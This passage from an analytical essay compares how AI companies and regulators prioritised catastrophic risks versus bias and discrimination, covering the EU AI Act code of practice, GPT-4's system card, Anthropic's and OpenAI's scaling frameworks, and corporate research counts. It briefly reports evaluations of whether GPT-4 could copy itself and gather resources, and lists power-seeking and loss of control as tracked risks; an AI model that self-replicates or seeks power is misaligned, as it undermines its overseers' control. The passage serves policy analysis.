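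This was only a partial victory for AI safety. Governments kept the parts of its agenda that looked most like national security, such as threats from terrorists or hostile states. The idea that a machine might itself become the adversary had less political support, though the British institute continued to research loss of control. Safety researchers who had warned against expanding their field to include bias could claim that events had proved them right about American politics. But governments dropped the word "safety" from both institutes' names, which suggests that politicians had tired of hearing about safety too.

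The European Union kept more of what both sides had won because it had passed a law. The law's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring, are due to take effect later.

The details of those duties have moved towards AI safety. In July 2025 independent experts completed a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. For models with systemic risk, it requires developers to examine four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination. Developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other dangers, but they have more freedom to decide that those risks are not serious enough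 to need further work.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

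## Did the rivalry change which risks companies worked on?

By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to hold back any model that was too useful for building weapons or too capable of acting on its own. Neither had made such a promise about a model that discriminates. AI safety researchers helped design these limits, so they probably influenced which dangers could stop a release. But the new limits didn't replace an earlier one for bias, and the companies went on filtering abusive content and testing for bias. There is little evidence that the limits reduced work on present harms.

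Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh claim that the tension between the communities influences which risks companies prioritise and which they sideline. They can't test this with their data, which come from the titles and abstracts of research papers. Companies' promises about what they would measure are better evidence, because a promise to stop a release can cost a company money.

### What did the companies promise to measure?

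OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document about a model's risks and safeguards. The card is part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and covers twelve areas, including hateful content, bias, privacy, disinformation, cyberattacks, weapons, effects on jobs, and "risky emergent behaviors" such as seeking power. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in subjects from fairness and education to alignment and nuclear risks.

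OpenAI found bias in both an early version of GPT-4 and the version it released. Some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. The released version would still help write a program that scored people's attractiveness by race and gender, though it added a caveat. OpenAI had automatic tests for hate speech and for advice on self-harm or crime, but its evidence on bias came largely from testers' examples. Its work on bias focused on stereotypes and demeaning language rather than on who gets a job or a loan.

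Testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines for research on weapons. It sometimes saved them several hours, though many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found that it probably couldn't yet. OpenAI reported all these results but did not name a score on bias or weapons that would have stopped the release.

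Six months later Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its Claude 2 model at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but can't yet cause a catastrophe. A model reaches level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-copying. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

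Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. If a biased hiring model cost a million applicants $10,000 each in lost wages, the total would be $10 billion, well below that scale. Even a larger loss of this kind probably wouldn't count, because Anthropic left out harms in which AI plays an indirect part in a wider social process. Anthropic called its work on bias, toxicity and misinformation "complementary" to the policy.

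OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. OpenAI would score its models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below.

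Persuasion was the category closest to the concerns of AI ethics. A medium score meant that a model was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A high score meant that the model could sway a whole country and so endanger its elections. OpenAI handled bias separately, in its wider safety work.

| Risk | GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | OpenAI's framework, December 2023 |
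|---|---|---|---|
| Biased output | Reported | Separate work | Separate work |
| Hateful or abusive content | Reported | Filters and refusals, but no release limit | Separate work |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Reported | Separate work | Could stop a release |
| Privacy | Reported | Separate work | Not a tracked category |
| Cyberattacks | Reported | Could stop a release | Could stop a release |
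| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Reported | Could stop a release | Could stop a release |
| Self-copying | Reported | Could stop a release | Could stop a release |

The two companies set these limits themselves and did most of the measuring. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative. The limits could stop a release only if a company kept its promise to follow them, and it could later change that promise.

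### How much did companies publish on responsible AI?

Most AI companies published no responsible AI research, meaning work on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. Nur Ahmed, a management researcher at MIT, and his colleagues counted peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 for *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024). They found that 89.9 percent of the 1,771 companies with an American AI patent had published none in this area.

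Many of those companies published no AI research of any kind, so it is fairer to count only the 519 that did. Of these, 34.5 percent (about 179) published at least one paper on responsible AI, and only about 58 published five or more in 13 years. But IBM, Google and Microsoft published as much of this research as elite universities. AI patents rarely cited it, which suggests that little of it reached inventions, though a company could fix a biased product without patenting anything.

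These figures can't show that companies preferred AI safety. Nur Ahmed and his colleagues used papers from three leading responsible AI conferences to train their software to recognise work on the subject, so it may have missed much alignment research. The count also stops in 2022. Most companies were already ignoring the ethics agenda before the public quarrel over extinction, so the quarrel can't be the main reason they ignored it.

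Later evidence is similar. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that 67 corporate papers on generative AI, or 4 percent, dealt with high-risk areas of use, compared with 6 percent of university papers. The sample included no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them. Something other than business interests must explain part of this gap, because universities don't sell chatbots.

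Published papers are an incomplete record of what companies worked on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts papers from three leading companies into 11 kinds of safety research, and notes that companies may keep such research secret if it could also make models more capable.

Stanford University's annual AI Index reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly tested their models on different responsible AI benchmarks, which made the results hard to compare. The lack of an agreed way to measure bias is a weak excuse for not promising to stop at a certain level of it, because OpenAI set limits for catastrophic risks while admitting that it didn't know where they should be.

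### Work on present harms continued

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, work on some present harms became a normal part of making a language model. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI removed some erotic material from the training data, taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and built classifiers to flag abuse. Anthropic's policy required similar measures for Claude 2, including refusals, a way for users to report bad answers, and automatic detection of harmful prompts. The AI Index reported in 2022 that papers with an industry co-author at the leading responsible AI conferences had increased by 71 percent in a year.

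Filters work best on harms in a model's output, such as insults, and do little for a job applicant rejected because of a model's bias. OpenAI acknowledged that refusals can even make bias worse if a model refuses to insult one group but will insult another.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that AI safety took over. The study examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see whether each acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest, 41 percent acknowledged discrimination and 2 percent acknowledged misalignment. Thirteen of those 100 companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, developed general-purpose AI. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment.

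Large developers talked about the ethics community's best-known concern far more than the safety community's. But the sample leaves out companies not listed on a stock exchange, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that published limits in 2023. Companies can also acknowledge a risk without acting on it. Saeri and colleagues had hoped to match each risk to the measures a company took against it, but the companies rarely gave enough detail.

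### What do the newer frameworks cover?

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* it would handle through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

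This removed the one release limit that covered a typical ethics concern. OpenAI also moved self-copying and nuclear weapons from its tracked categories to a list of subjects for further research, because they did not yet meet its conditions for tracking. The decision demoted concerns of both communities, so it is hard to describe as a victory for either.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, took effect on 2 April 2026. It still covers catastrophic risks, not bias. It relies heavily on published risk reports and sets rules for outside review. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a February rewrite had weakened the company's original promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise would no longer apply if Anthropic didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

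### Why did only catastrophic risks get release limits?

There are at least four possible reasons: AI safety researchers persuaded the companies, the limits suited the companies commercially, the law already dealt with discrimination, or the models were becoming dangerous. Several could be true together, so it is useful to compare them by what each can explain that the others can't.

AI safety researchers' names and ideas appear in the companies' frameworks, as would be expected if the researchers influenced which risks the companies worked on. Anthropic wrote its policy in the spirit of a design by Christiano and ARC Evals, ARC's testing team, and thanked the team for substantial advice. OpenAI then praised such policies and encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones. Both companies set limits on models' ability to copy themselves, a concern that came out of AI safety and that ARC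 had already tested for in GPT-4.

This is good evidence about who designed the limits, but it doesn't show that AI ethics lost out as a result. Showing that would require an early draft with a limit on discrimination that a company later removed, or a record of a company moving money from bias tests to weapons tests. No such draft or record has become public.

Staff may also have influenced which risks companies worked on. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Nur Ahmed and Nan Jia (2024) compared the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 companies with job advertisements, research and patents. They argue that companies adopt such principles partly to attract AI scientists, who care about them. By the same reasoning, a lab that wanted to hire people worried about catastrophe had a reason to promise limits. The comparison is imperfect, because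 adopting principles constrains a company less than promising to stop a release.

A company motivated by commercial interest would want to look responsible with little effect on its business, so it would set limits its current products already meet and loosen them when they start to get in the way. Anthropic said its policy did not alter current uses of Claude, which fits the first part of this pattern, and its 2026 retreat from the promise to pause fits the second. However, Anthropic had expected the rules for level 3 to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and a company that cared only about appearances could have promised less.

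Commercial interest is a better explanation than the rivalry for why companies took some present harms more seriously than others. A company loses customers when its chatbot produces slurs, but it may not when its hiring model rejects qualified women, because the customer is the employer. OpenAI measured hate speech automatically but largely left testing of job and loan decisions to whoever used the model to make them. The rivalry with AI safety doesn't explain that choice, since hate speech and discrimination are both present harms.

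Discrimination in hiring was already illegal, so companies may have left it to their lawyers and set voluntary limits only for dangers that no law covered. A researcher could test this by comparing countries with strong and weak discrimination laws, or by checking whether companies set voluntary limits on present harms that remain legal. Nobody seems to have made the first comparison. The figures from Saeri and colleagues, who searched every company's annual report, are at least consistent with the explanation. Managers use these reports to tell investors about possible costs, and a discrimination lawsuit is a more familiar cost than a misaligned model.

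Existing law is the weakest of the four explanations. Making a biological weapon and breaking into a computer network are also illegal, yet companies set limits related to both. In all these cases, the law applies first to the person who misuses the model or the employer who relies on it, and much less clearly to the developer. Most political misinformation is legal, yet only OpenAI set a limit related to it, and then withdrew it.

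Rising capability seems to explain only part of why companies adopted limits in 2023, because they did so before test results showed a need for them. GPT-4 was poor at turning software flaws into working attacks, and Anthropic judged that existing models did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic acted because it thought the next generation might pose one. Rising capability made that forecast plausible, but AI safety researchers had argued for years that companies should prepare before the danger arrived.

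Meta is the best case for separating the effect of AI capability from the influence of the AI safety community, because its leaders, including chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, rejected the idea that AI could cause human extinction. The framework Meta published in February 2025 set limits for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for loss of control. Meta wasn't responding to capability alone, since it had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that it would publish a framework. Still, its choice of limits suggests that companies would eventually have set limits on weapons without much pressure from the AI safety community, and that the limits on self-copying at Anthropic and OpenAI owed more to that community.
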